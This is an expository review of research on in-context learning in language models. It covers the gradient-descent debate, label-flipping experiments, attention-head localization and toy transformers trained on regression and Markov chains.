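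### The dispute over pretrained language models

All of these networks were trained only on the kind of prompts used to test them, whereas language models train on ordinary text, which seldom consists of input-output pairs from a single function. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) centre their objection on this difference. They distinguish the claim that some set of weights performs gradient descent, which is all the constructions support, from the claim that pretraining on text produces such weights.

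Some of their evidence concerns the weights. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, the construction by von Oswald and colleagues would require over 99.99% of the entries in certain attention matrices to be zero. Far fewer of LLaMA's entries are even close to zero. This evidence is not decisive because, as von Oswald and colleagues note, only certain products of the matrices matter, so many sets of weights can compute the same thing.

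Language models' predictions depend on the order of the examples, which is a harder problem for the theory. A gradient step on all the examples at once adds up their contributions, so it gives the same result in any order. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight labelled news items in ten different orders. Its predictions varied much more than they did after fine-tuning on those items, even with versions of gradient descent that take the examples one at a time. This rules out an exact equivalence with ordinary gradient descent and would also rule out one with exact least squares, but it doesn't rule out an approximate procedure that gives some positions in the prompt more influence than others.

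Shen and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on four classification tasks. Fine-tuning on eight examples worked badly. On the news items it reached 42% accuracy, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%, while prompting usually did better with only a few. The two methods changed the model's predictions differently. Reordering the examples in a prompt changed the ten most likely next tokens less than switching from prompting to fine-tuning did.

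These results are strong evidence against the idea that a prompt works as a hidden fine-tuning of the whole model. They are weaker evidence against the constructions, in which the network fits a small function inside its activations without changing its own weights. Shen and colleagues tried to test this case by fine-tuning selected parts of LLaMA, but acknowledge that they could not search every part where such a function might be. They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

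### Context as an implicit change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, avoid the special assumptions about weights and attention. In a transformer, attention passes its result to a small network that begins by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, *W*. Suppose this network would receive the vector *a* without the examples and *a* + *d* with them. One can then remove the examples and get the same result by changing the weights:

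W(a + d) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

With single numbers instead of vectors, let W = 2, a = 3 and d = 1.5. With the examples, the result is 2 × (3 + 1.5) = 9. The formula gives ΔW = 1, and (2 + 1) × 3 is also 9. For vectors, ΔW is a matrix of rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single row. It is the smallest change that gives the same result. Dherin and colleagues checked a fuller version of the formula on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million.

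Under the formula, the examples have the same effect as a change of weights would, but the weights do not change when the model runs. The formula also holds for any text in the prompt, relevant or not, and for a network with random weights, so it cannot explain why good examples improve the answers.

Dherin and colleagues also show that adding the tokens one by one produces a series of changes that resembles gradient descent. They concede that this follows from algebra, since any series of changes takes that form if the loss is chosen to suit it. Their experiment is more informative: they fine-tuned the regression network on the examples and compared the result with the implied changes. Both reduced the error similarly, and the changes pointed in similar directions. But this network was also trained for regression, so Shen and colleagues' objection still applies.

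The implied change, ΔW, also differs from fine-tuning because it depends on the query and must be recomputed for each token, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all future inputs. In a one-layer network, Dherin and colleagues could replace these separate changes with a single fixed change that worked approximately for new queries, and the approximation improved when they computed that change from more queries.

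### Regression by ordinary language models

The mechanism is uncertain, but researchers can still test whether models trained on text behave as if they fit functions. Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, gave 12 unmodified language models lists of examples written out as text, such as "Feature 1", "Feature 2" and "Output", each with a number. They gave the same data to standard statistical methods. In one task with 50 examples, only one of three inputs affected the output. The average errors over 100 runs were:

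| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression (least squares) | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

Vacareanu and colleagues stress that language models can beat methods such as random forests, but that comparison flatters the models a little. A random forest averages the outputs of earlier examples, so it fits a straight line poorly, and the researchers left all the standard methods at their default settings. Claude 3 Opus's closeness to least squares is much more impressive. The outputs in this task were typically in the tens, so a model could hardly get within 0.14 by copying or averaging nearby examples. GPT-4's error was almost 20 times that of least squares, which is compatible with a much rougher procedure.

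The models also did well on curves. On a function the researchers invented, a rising line with waves on it, eight of the ten best methods were language models. The models struggled when the outputs came from neural networks with random weights, although they generally still beat simple guesses such as the average output. One possible reason is that text contains many simple formulas and nothing like the output of a random network. If so, the models' prior training limits what they can fit. Vacareanu and colleagues can't fully rule out that some models were trained on the better-known test functions, which is why they invented new ones.

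It is somewhat surprising that language models can do this. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (2026) notes that number tokens and the usual training loss do not directly encode numerical distance. If the correct token is "20", the loss gives no more credit for "19" than for "90".

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and a stricter standard of comparison. It tested three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, on random functions drawn from Gaussian processes, which let an experimenter set how smooth the functions are. Each prompt contained up to 49 noisy examples. The lower limit on the error came from a regression method that was given the functions' smoothness, and the upper limit came from repeating the output of the nearest example.

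The models' errors were generally close to the lower limit and well below the upper one, even when each input had four numbers. The two larger models did better than the smallest but did not differ significantly from each other. Akata and colleagues conclude that the models are not simply recalling earlier examples.

That rules out only the simplest kind of copying. When outputs are noisy, an average of several nearby examples also predicts better than the single nearest one, and attention is well suited to computing such an average. The regression method that set the lower limit also predicts with a weighted sum of the example outputs. Unlike the weights in an average, its weights can be negative or add up to more than 1, so it can predict values outside the range of those outputs. For a smooth curve with examples on both sides of the query, a good average and a fitted function give similar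 answers.

Akata and colleagues also examined what sort of function the models' predictions favor. For functions of one input, the predictions looked most likely under the assumption that the functions were rough, whereas people tend to expect smooth ones. Part of this result comes from the method, because assuming rough functions allows a wide range of predictions and so makes almost any prediction look plausible. After a correction, the predictions still seemed to favor functions that change over short distances. Further training on smooth functions shifted this tendency and brought the errors on new smooth functions closer to the lower limit.

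## Whether the pairing of inputs and outputs matters

The pairing of inputs and outputs matters if a model fits a function to its examples, but not if it only recognizes a familiar task. Researchers can therefore distinguish these two cases, at least roughly, by changing only the labels in a prompt. Most have used classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative.

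| Labels in the examples | A model that only recognizes the task | A model that learns the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right answers | Right answers |
| Random | Right answers | Close to guessing |
| Flipped, so that "positive" and "negative" trade places | Right answers | Reversed answers |
| Meaningless, such as "foo" and "bar" | Close to guessing | Right answers, in the new labels |

An ordinary prompt with correct labels can't show whether a model is repeating a known process or inferring a new transformation. If the labels are meaningless, recognition alone isn't enough, because identifying the inputs as film reviews doesn't establish whether "foo" means good or bad.

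### Random labels

The debate began when Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave language models 16 examples with labels drawn at random from the possible ones. They tested six models, ranging from 774 million to 175 billion weights (GPT-3), and scored each by both the direct and the channel method. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice data sets, but tested the two largest models on only six of them.

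Replacing the examples' correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and the models generally still did better than with no examples. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification, but in multiple choice it kept 97% of the improvement from correct examples.

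To find out what the examples contributed, Min and colleagues changed other features one at a time. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from elsewhere lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under the direct method, but by at most 2 under the channel method, which doesn't have to predict the label. Listing only the inputs or only the labels was about as bad as giving no examples, or worse. So the models were using the kind of input, the set of possible answers and the layout. Min and colleagues concluded that if learning means learning how inputs pair with labels, language models do not learn new tasks from a prompt, though they allowed that adapting to the inputs, labels and format is learning in a broader sense.

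The result fits the Bayesian account, but Min and colleagues mention that several of their models, under the direct method, were not significantly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets. In those cases, random labels could not have lowered accuracy much.

### Why the first result understated the effect

Two replies followed. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected to averaging over data sets that behave very differently. They varied the percentage of correct labels, *s*, on 17 classification sets and fitted a straight line:

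accuracy = b₀ + b₁ × s

In Yoo and colleagues' setup, the slope b₁ was as high as 0.31, meaning that accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of correct labels lost. Random labels on a two-class task are right about half the time, so by this slope they would lower accuracy by about 15 points, several times the average loss in the original experiment. Much of the difference comes from seemingly minor choices, such as using the direct method, which they found to be more sensitive to wrong labels than the channel method.

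The slopes for individual data sets ranged from slightly below zero to about 0.8. The highest was on a hate speech data set, where GPT-J's accuracy was about 80 points higher with fully correct labels than with fully wrong ones. Some of that gap may not be due to pairing, because when one label is much more common than the other, flipping the labels also changes which one appears most often in the examples. When Yoo and colleagues balanced the labels on such uneven sets, the average slope was still 0.31 for GPT-J and 0.19 for the larger GPT-NeoX. The slope was low mainly on tasks that the models could barely do.

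Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) argued in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* that accuracy is too coarse a measure of the effect of random labels. If random labels reduce the probability of the right answer from 0.95 to 0.60, the model is much less confident, but its accuracy on that item is unchanged because the right answer is still the most likely one. They instead measured the logarithm of the right label's probability, for every number of examples that would fit in the prompt. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters did worse with random labels on all nine data sets. On film reviews the difference was 0.51, so the right label typically got about 1.7 times as much probability when the examples were labelled correctly. On one set of paraphrases the difference was only 0.04.

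Kossen and colleagues also found that the harm grows with the number of examples and tends to be greater in larger models. Min and colleagues mostly used 16 examples, and only one of their models had more than 20 billion weights. Their measurements were sound, but they tested under conditions where the pairing matters least.

### Flipped and meaningless labels

Random labels are a limited test of learning because they contain no rule to learn. A lower score shows that the labels affected the model's answers, but the model may only have become less certain. Flipped labels follow a consistent rule that contradicts what the model learned in training. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, tested flipped labels on five families of models from OpenAI and Google, with 16 examples per class. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a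 model that followed the flipped examples would score below 50%.

The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, fairly close to the 9.7% that perfect reversal would have produced. Small models hardly changed their answers. The original GPT-3, despite its 175 billion weights, fell only to about the level of guessing, which suggests that the examples had cancelled its prior knowledge without replacing it.

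When "foo" and "bar" replaced the natural labels, small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM performed at chance with 8 and 62 billion weights and well above chance with 540 billion. Wei and colleagues describe the ability to learn unrelated labels like these, and the ability to follow flipped labels, as emerging with scale.

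Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM with extra training on tasks phrased as instructions. With meaningless labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM did 9.6 points better than the smallest PaLM. With flipped labels, however, PaLM's accuracy went as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model fell below the accuracy of random guessing. The extra training made the models better at attaching a new label to a category, but also more inclined to use "positive" and "negative" in their usual sense.

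Kossen and colleagues dispute the sharp division by size. They found that models well below the size of PaLM do change their predictions when the labels are flipped, and can predict the flipped labels better than chance. But the predictions never became as certain as those for correct labels, and they levelled off before the prompt was full, so more examples would probably not have closed the gap. Telling the model about the flip in the prompt helped at first, but made no difference once there were many examples. When the labels were A and B, the models learned either assignment equally well, more slowly than correct labels but faster than flipped ones. This order would make sense if the model learns the pairing from the examples but starts with preferences from training, which favor the correct labels over the flipped ones and neither assignment of A and B.

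Pan and colleagues adapted these tests to measure task recognition and task learning separately. They used 16 classification datasets and three families of models, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, with 350 million to 175 billion weights. They measured recognition by accuracy with random labels. To measure learning, they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols. They reassigned these in every prompt because the models tended to associate even "0" with "negative".

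Recognition was present in the smallest models. With eight examples, the smallest GPT-3 beat guessing by about 10 points. Recognition stayed at roughly the same level in larger models and with more examples. Task learning was weak in small models regardless of the number of examples, but in large models it improved steeply with model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with real ones. Task learning improved less steeply on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

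Differences in model size and number of examples explain much of the disagreement. In a small model with few examples, nearly all the benefit comes from recognizing a known task, so shuffling the labels does little. In a large model, accuracy with random labels doesn't measure only recognition, because a model that uses the pairing will also be misled by a random one. Accuracy with random labels might stay flat as models grow because better recognition is offset by greater sensitivity to noise.

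### Tests on newer models

All of these results are from 2022 and 2023 and come from models far less capable than current ones. More recent tests mostly confirm that models use the pairing, and that they have trouble when a familiar label is given a new meaning.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave up to eight examples to eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. On film reviews, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B got 92.5% right with correct labels and 47.4% with flipped ones, so just over half of its answers followed the flipped rule. On sentiment tasks, one flipped example lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so the model was moving towards the new rule and might have gone further with more examples. These results don't support as strong a conclusion as Krishna Kumar's, which is that small models cannot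 flip their labels. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a language model adopted flipped labels for financial sentences, though it needed substantially more examples than to adopt a persona.

Given more than a hundred examples, current models closely follow a changed pairing of inputs and outputs. *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction* (Zhao, Voinea and Mabesoone, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and two models that only choose among given labels. The inputs were peptides (short chains of amino acids), and the labels recorded properties such as whether a peptide assembles itself into larger structures. Each prompt contained 120 to 328 examples. The score was macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare classes the same weight as common ones.

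The average score was about 0.63 with correct labels, 0.41 with no examples and 0.20 with every label wrong. Scores were lower with wrong labels than with no examples in 22 of the 25 combinations of model and task, including every task for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek and Gemma. A model that only recognized the task would have scored at least as well with wrong labels as with no examples. One of the data sets came from a study published after the models' training ended, so the models are unlikely to have memorized it.

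Peptides are an easier case than film reviews, because a model has weaker expectations about which peptides assemble themselves than about what "positive" means. Even on an unfamiliar task, the meaning of the labels can matter. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), researchers disturbed a model's internal values with either dropout, which sets some of them to zero, or Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to them. The model had to learn from examples which was which. Qwen3-32B learned better with the correct names, or synonyms for them, than with the names swapped. When the labels were arbitrary, such as X and Y, swapping them made no such difference.

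Examples can also help models overcome misleading prior knowledge. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 on altered pictures, for which the models' expectations from training lead to the wrong answer. As the number of examples increased from 0 to 16, the probability of the right answer rose sharply for altered pictures and hardly changed for normal ones.

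### Separate attention heads for recognition and learning

If recognition and learning are different processes, different parts of the network may carry them out. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for the attention heads responsible. Their method uses the way a transformer chooses its next token. Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction, and the token's score depends on how far the model's final internal vector points in that direction. The directions of the possible labels together define a small region of the vector space, which they call the task subspace.

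Suppose a toy model has a vector of three numbers that are its scores for "positive", "negative" and an irrelevant word, "the".

| Stage | "positive" | "negative" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either head | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A recognition head adds (3, 3, 0) | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| A learning head adds (1, −1, 0) | 5 | 3 | 3 |

At first the model would write "the". The recognition head raises both labels equally, so the answer will be one of them, and the learning head then separates the right label from the wrong one. Yang, Cho and Inoue score each head on both counts:

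recognition score = length of the part of the head's output that lies in the task subspace

learning score = average lead it gives the right label over the wrong ones / recognition score

In the toy model, the first head has a recognition score of √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 and a learning score of 0. The second has a recognition score of √2 ≈ 1.4 and a learning score of 2/1.4 ≈ 1.4.

They applied this to six open models with 3 to 34 billion weights, mainly Llama 3 8B, using seven classification datasets and eight examples per prompt. When they disabled the 3% of heads with the highest recognition scores, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also fell sharply. When they disabled the 3% with the highest learning scores, accuracy fell by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels.

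Recognition heads attend mainly to the labels in the examples, and they are largely the same heads across data sets. Induction heads are associated more with recognition than with learning. On average, the top 10% of induction heads rank at around the top 20% for recognition but only around the top 50% for learning. This is expected, because an induction head that matches only the arrow before the answer promotes every label in the examples. Disabling induction heads also had much the same effect as disabling recognition heads, although heads that belong to both groups may account for some of the similarity.

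The learning heads are harder to interpret because they attend mostly to the query, not to the examples, and any head that favours the right answer scores well. A head that links "wonderful" with "positive" because of pretraining would qualify without having learned anything from the prompt. But when Yang, Cho and Inoue replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as 0 and 1, disabling the learning heads still lowered accuracy about as much as before, so at least some of them must help to apply a pairing that only the prompt contains.

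*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) shows how strongly the set of labels in the examples constrains a model's answer. The paper tested six models without instruction tuning, each with up to 8 billion weights. In one test, the models saw eight descriptions of animals, each followed by one of five nonsense words, such as "vex" or "orb". They then had to name an animal from a description that fitted a dog. The models put 42 to 67% of their probability on the five nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

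Liu argues that this contradicts the Bayesian account, because a Bayesian reasoner should learn nothing from varied nonsense. That seems hasty, because eight nonsense answers in a row are good evidence that the ninth will be nonsense too. The result does help explain why random labels did so little harm in 2022. Those labels were still drawn from the right set, so they preserved the information used in recognition.

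### Examples that contain mistakes

People who write prompts seldom flip their labels on purpose, but they do make mistakes. Suppose someone who forgets to carry has supplied these sums:

```
14 + 23 -> 37
58 + 27 -> 75
36 + 48 -> 74
47 + 39 ->
```

Suppose the examples are additions by someone who never carries, and the correct answer to the next problem is 86, but that person would write 76. A model that recognizes addition and ignores the errors gives 86, while a model that follows the pairing gives 76. The second model has done more task learning, because it could only have learned to drop the carry from the examples. It has also replicated the reference process, including its errors. Following a changed pairing therefore proves that a model has learned from its examples, but it may have learned only to do what their source did, without working out what the source was trying to do.

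In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models, including GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, up to 40 examples with consistently wrong labels, so that every input of one class carried the name of another. They compare this with a programmer who prompts a coding model with insecure code and gets more insecure code back. With 40 such examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower than with correct labels. It was 15 points lower with random labels and 12 points lower when half were wrong. Tasks with more than two classes also let them check whether the model was confused or was following the wrong rule. As examples were added, GPT-J chose the label that the wrong rule called for increasingly often, eventually at twice the initial rate.

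Applying the model's final output step early gives a provisional answer at each layer. In the early layers, correct and incorrect examples led to similar accuracy. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every data set. Discarding everything after layer 16 raised average accuracy from 37% to 48% when the labels were wrong, and lowered it by less than 2 points when they were correct. The late layers contain attention heads that attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and copy them, whether or not they are correct. Disabling five of these heads reduced the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect prompts by 39%, and barely lowered accuracy when the labels were correct.

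Liu found a similar sequence in Llama 3.2 1B. When the prompt gave eight examples all labelled "cat" and then described a dog, the middle layers still favoured "dog" almost every time, but the later layers reversed this completely. Here it is debatable whether the final answer is a mistake, since "always say cat" fits all eight examples. In both studies, the familiar answer was available partway through the model, and the later layers replaced it with the answer the prompt suggested.

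That doesn't protect a model when the rule exists only in the prompt. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) used two tasks that models can't do without examples. In one, the model has to infer which arithmetic operation an unknown symbol stands for. In the other, invented words stand for real ones; for example, "blimontar glemorax" means "red hat". They gave up to eight examples to four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, with up to 8 billion weights, and changed one example to follow a different rule.

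A person who saw seven arithmetic examples that fit addition and one that fit multiplication would probably assume the odd one was a mistake. When one example was altered, the models lost 16 points of accuracy on average, and 58 in the worst case. On the arithmetic task, when the altered example turned a right answer into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B had used that example's operation 81% of the time. Internal measurements showed traces of both rules in the middle layers, but clear predictions formed only in the late layers, where the probabilities of both rules rose together.

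The damage also depended on the altered example's position in the list, although each example carried the same amount of evidence. Kossen and colleagues found a related effect in 2023 when they gave models equal numbers of correct and flipped examples and varied only the order. The models leaned towards the usual meaning of the labels when the correct examples came last, and towards the reverse when the flipped ones did.

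## Whether a model can learn a mapping it never met in training

Researchers can't be sure that a flipped label or an invented operator is new to a large model, because they can't search its training text for every earlier version of the rule. To be certain, some train small transformers on data they generate themselves, so they know every task in the training set and can test the network on one they left out.

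The results depend heavily on the training set. Garg and colleagues trained a network on thousands or millions of linear functions, and it could fit new ones. The networks that Xie and colleagues trained on five concepts failed on new concepts.

### A threshold in the number of training tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of pretraining tasks. Each task was a linear function of eight inputs, and each prompt gave up to 16 examples with noisy outputs. Training reused the same fixed set of functions, with new inputs each time.

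Two ideal predictors serve as benchmarks for the model. The memorizing predictor averages only the training functions, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. No method has a lower expected error on the training tasks. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, which can produce any linear function and is the best possible method for new ones.

Suppose the training set contained only y = 2x and y = 5x, and the prompt gives 1 -> 7 and 2 -> 14, with 3 as the query. The correct rule is y = 7x, so the answer is 21. The memorizing predictor puts nearly all its weight on y = 5x, the closer of the two training functions, and predicts 15. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.25 estimates a slope of 35/5.25 ≈ 6.67 and predicts 20. More examples would bring ridge regression closer to 21, but the memorizing predictor would stay at 15.

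With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor and did badly on new functions. With more functions, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then trained on more prompts without adding functions. Up to a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ functions (16,384 and 32,768), the extra training favoured memorizing. Above the threshold, it made the transformer more like ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given a lower training error.

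The simplest Bayesian account gives a task absent from training a prior of zero, so it has trouble explaining how a model could learn one. Raventós and colleagues found that a transformer did better on new functions than a memorizing predictor, even when they blurred the predictor by the best possible amount so that each training function also covered similar ones. This suggests that rough memory of the training functions doesn't fully explain the transformer's performance.

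The threshold varies with the experimental setup. For a smaller network, it lay between 2¹¹ and 2¹². It roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the number of inputs, and it fell when they penalized large weights. Later studies have mostly tried to explain why the threshold exists.

### Four strategies for predicting a Markov chain

The most detailed explanation comes from Gibson, Cui and Reddy, in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They used Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. A table of 100 probabilities describes a chain with ten states. They drew *K* such tables at random, kept them fixed, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from the chains. The setting comes from *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), which had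 already found four strategies in these networks.

Take the sequence A B A B A C A B A. The network has to predict what follows the last A.

| Strategy | What the network takes from the sequence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One-point generalizing | How often each state occurs | A 56%, B 33%, C 11% |
| Two-point generalizing | What followed A earlier | B 75%, C 25% |
| One-point memorizing | Which training chain produces states this often | That chain's stored probabilities after A |
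| Two-point memorizing | Which training chain produces these pairs of states | That chain's stored probabilities after A |

Every network started with one-point generalizing. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains then moved to one-point memorizing and gradually to two-point memorizing, and they failed on chains from outside the training set. Networks trained on more than 94 chains switched abruptly to two-point generalizing, the best strategy for an unseen chain. But with enough further training, those with between 94 and an estimated 7,000 chains memorized them and lost the ability to handle new ones. Gibson and colleagues expect networks trained on more than 7,000 chains to keep this ability indefinitely.

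To find the parts of the network behind each strategy, the researchers replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the predictions changed. Two-point generalizing relies on a statistical version of the induction head, which averages the states that followed each earlier A. In the example, this gives B three times in four.

Two-point memorizing uses a different circuit. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, and the second layer's attention averages these vectors over the whole sequence to form a task vector, like those that Hendel and colleagues found in language models. The small feedforward network after the attention combines the task vector with the current state to produce the stored probabilities. When the researchers inserted a task vector from one chain's sequence into another's, the network predicted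 according to the first chain's table. Further tests indicated that the vector records which chain is likely, not the chain's probabilities.

Copying and retrieval each have an identifiable circuit here, and the same architecture can develop either one, depending on its training data. But Gibson and colleagues also built a stripped-down network with only the task-vector circuit, and it could predict unseen chains nearly as well as possible, provided that it trained on enough chains and its task vector was large enough to hold all 100 probabilities. Finding a task vector in a language model therefore doesn't prove that the model is retrieving a known task.

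"Generalizing" has a narrow meaning in this study. The network learns from its context, since the chain is new and its statistics appear only in the prompt, but it only replicates those statistics. It counts what followed state A and predicts the same proportions. If the sequence ends in a state that has not occurred before, the induction head has nothing to match. A network could be perfect at two-point generalizing and still be unable to infer a rule like "swap the two digits and add 3".

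### Why the ability can appear and then vanish

The threshold at 94 chains seems to be the result of a race. Memorizing takes longer when there are more chains, while the induction head takes about the same time to form regardless. Suppose the network's output is a blend of two circuits' predictions:

p = g × p₁ + (1 − g) × p₂

If the first circuit gives the correct state a probability of 0.4 and the second gives it 0.3, training raises *g*. The second circuit then improves more slowly, because changes to its weights are scaled by 1 − *g*. The model can therefore end up relying on the circuit that was slightly better early in training, even if the other would eventually have been better.

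Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains from different random starting points. Some formed the induction head early, and others had not formed it after 50,000 steps. The researchers also found that slowing the growth of the induction circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and that telling the network which chain it was seeing, which speeds up memorizing, raised it about tenfold. These interventions are better evidence for the race than the timing alone. The results also agree with *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, which found in another small transformer that the circuits for memorizing and generalizing are largely independent.

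The induction head forms suddenly because its two halves, recording the previous state and reading that record in the second layer, are of little use separately. Gibson and colleagues traced its start to weak regularities in the data. For example, a chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, so attending to the previous state slightly reduces the error. Once both halves are strong enough, the error drops sharply.

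Later in training, memorizing can replace generalizing because it predicts the training chains more accurately. A network that relies on counting transitions has almost nothing to count early in a sequence, while one that recognizes the chain can immediately use its whole transition table. Because training only rewards lower error on the training chains, it favours memorizing as long as the network can store the tables. The resulting loss of the ability to generalize is a form of overfitting.

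The upper threshold is the number of chains, *K*, above which the network can't memorize them. Nobody has observed it directly, because a network that has not yet memorized the chains might still do so later. Gibson and colleagues measured how long networks kept generalizing at different values of *K* and found that the duration grows approximately as 1/(7,000 − K)². Moving from 3,500 chains to 5,250 halves the distance to the threshold, so generalizing should last about four times as long. Extrapolating the share of chains that the networks memorized put the threshold nearer 5,000. In the stripped-down network, the main limit on memorization was the feedforward network that turns task vectors into probabilities. Removing one of its hidden layers lowered the threshold by a factor of ten.

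### Functions from outside the training family

Regression is a harder test than a Markov chain because the correct output usually isn't in the prompt. If a network trained on other lines sees examples of y = 7x and answers 21 for x = 3, it has inferred a mapping and applied it to a new input. But the new line still belongs to the same family of functions as the training lines. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, asked what happens when the function comes from a family the model never saw in training.

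They trained separate networks on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks, each with 20 inputs, and then tested every network on all three. Each network did well on the family it was trained on. On the other two, given enough examples, its error was close to that of a function from its training family fitted to the examples by gradient descent. A network trained on lines through zero would thus fit such a line to 1 -> 1, 2 -> 4 and 3 -> 9. The best-fitting line has a slope of 36/14 ≈ 2.57, which gives about 10.3 for the query 4, while the correct answer is 16.

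The pattern of errors supports this explanation. The networks trained on linear and quadratic functions did especially badly on functions from another family when given exactly 20 examples. Linear regression has the same weakness when the number of examples equals the number of unknowns. The fitted function must then pass through every point, however poorly it suits the data, so its coefficients can become very large.

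Wang and colleagues also trained one network on all three families and tested it on four others, including square roots and cubic functions. On each, its error was close to that of whichever single-family network did best. They conclude that in-context learning picks a function from the training family and adjusts it to the examples. For a simplified setting, they analysed how the ideal predictor weighs two training tasks, A and B:

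new odds of A to B = old odds × e^(input term + fit term)

The input term favours the task whose training inputs look more like those in the prompt. The fit term favours the task whose function has the smaller error on the examples. Neither term depends on whether the correct function was in training, so the predictor selects the best match from the tasks it was trained on.

Wang and colleagues trained networks to compute a linear function, find an earlier example with the same result and repeat its label. As the training labels became more varied, the networks handled labels that were not in the training data. When the researchers replaced the linear function with a quadratic one, more variety no longer helped, even though the right label was in the prompt. In the experiments with labels like "foo" and "bar", a model may therefore classify reviews because it can already separate good ones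 from bad ones and only has to look up the new names.

Wang and colleagues describe their result as a failure to learn "truly novel functions". This doesn't contradict Raventós and colleagues, who counted an unseen line as a new task even though it belongs to the same family as the training lines. Training on more functions from the same family did not help Wang and colleagues' networks learn functions outside that family, so the threshold Raventós and colleagues reported in 2023 seems to apply only within a family.

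### How far a test task is from the training tasks

Even among linear functions, whether a model can learn a new one from examples depends on which ones it was trained on. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) represented each linear function of ten inputs as an arrow of length 1. They trained networks only on functions whose arrows lay within a certain angle of a fixed direction, then measured the error on functions at all angles up to nearly the opposite direction.

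When the training arrows extended less than about 120° from the fixed direction, the networks did well inside the training region and worse outside it. With a wider range, the error was low everywhere, including in the part of the space left out of training. A Bayesian predictor limited to the training region could do no better than choose the nearest arrow inside it, so the networks trained on the wider range had gone beyond their training tasks.

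The range of directions missing from training was fairly small, though. In ten dimensions, a region extending 120° from its centre contains about 94% of all directions. In three dimensions it contains 75%, and the threshold there was also near 120°. The threshold rose to about 135° with noisy outputs. It was also about 135° for one kind of nonlinear function, but about 60° for another, whose parameters were drawn differently.

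Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 networks with different angles and between 4 and 2,048 training tasks. Some failed on all new tasks, some succeeded only inside the training region, and some succeeded everywhere. Success everywhere required both a wide spread and enough tasks. A narrow spread helped when the prompt held only a few examples. Networks trained on a small region then did better than least squares on new tasks from that region, because their training had already narrowed the range of possible tasks.

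Networks can also fail when the rule stays within the training range but the inputs do not. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, trained transformers on linear functions of ten inputs, each centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The transformers got somewhat worse when they moved the centre to 2, and in-context learning broke down when they moved it to 4. Least squares doesn't depend on where the inputs are centred, so a network that had learned it as a general procedure would have been unaffected. Goddard and colleagues suggest that more varied training inputs might prevent the failure, and in their test the networks improved with variety, though not smoothly.

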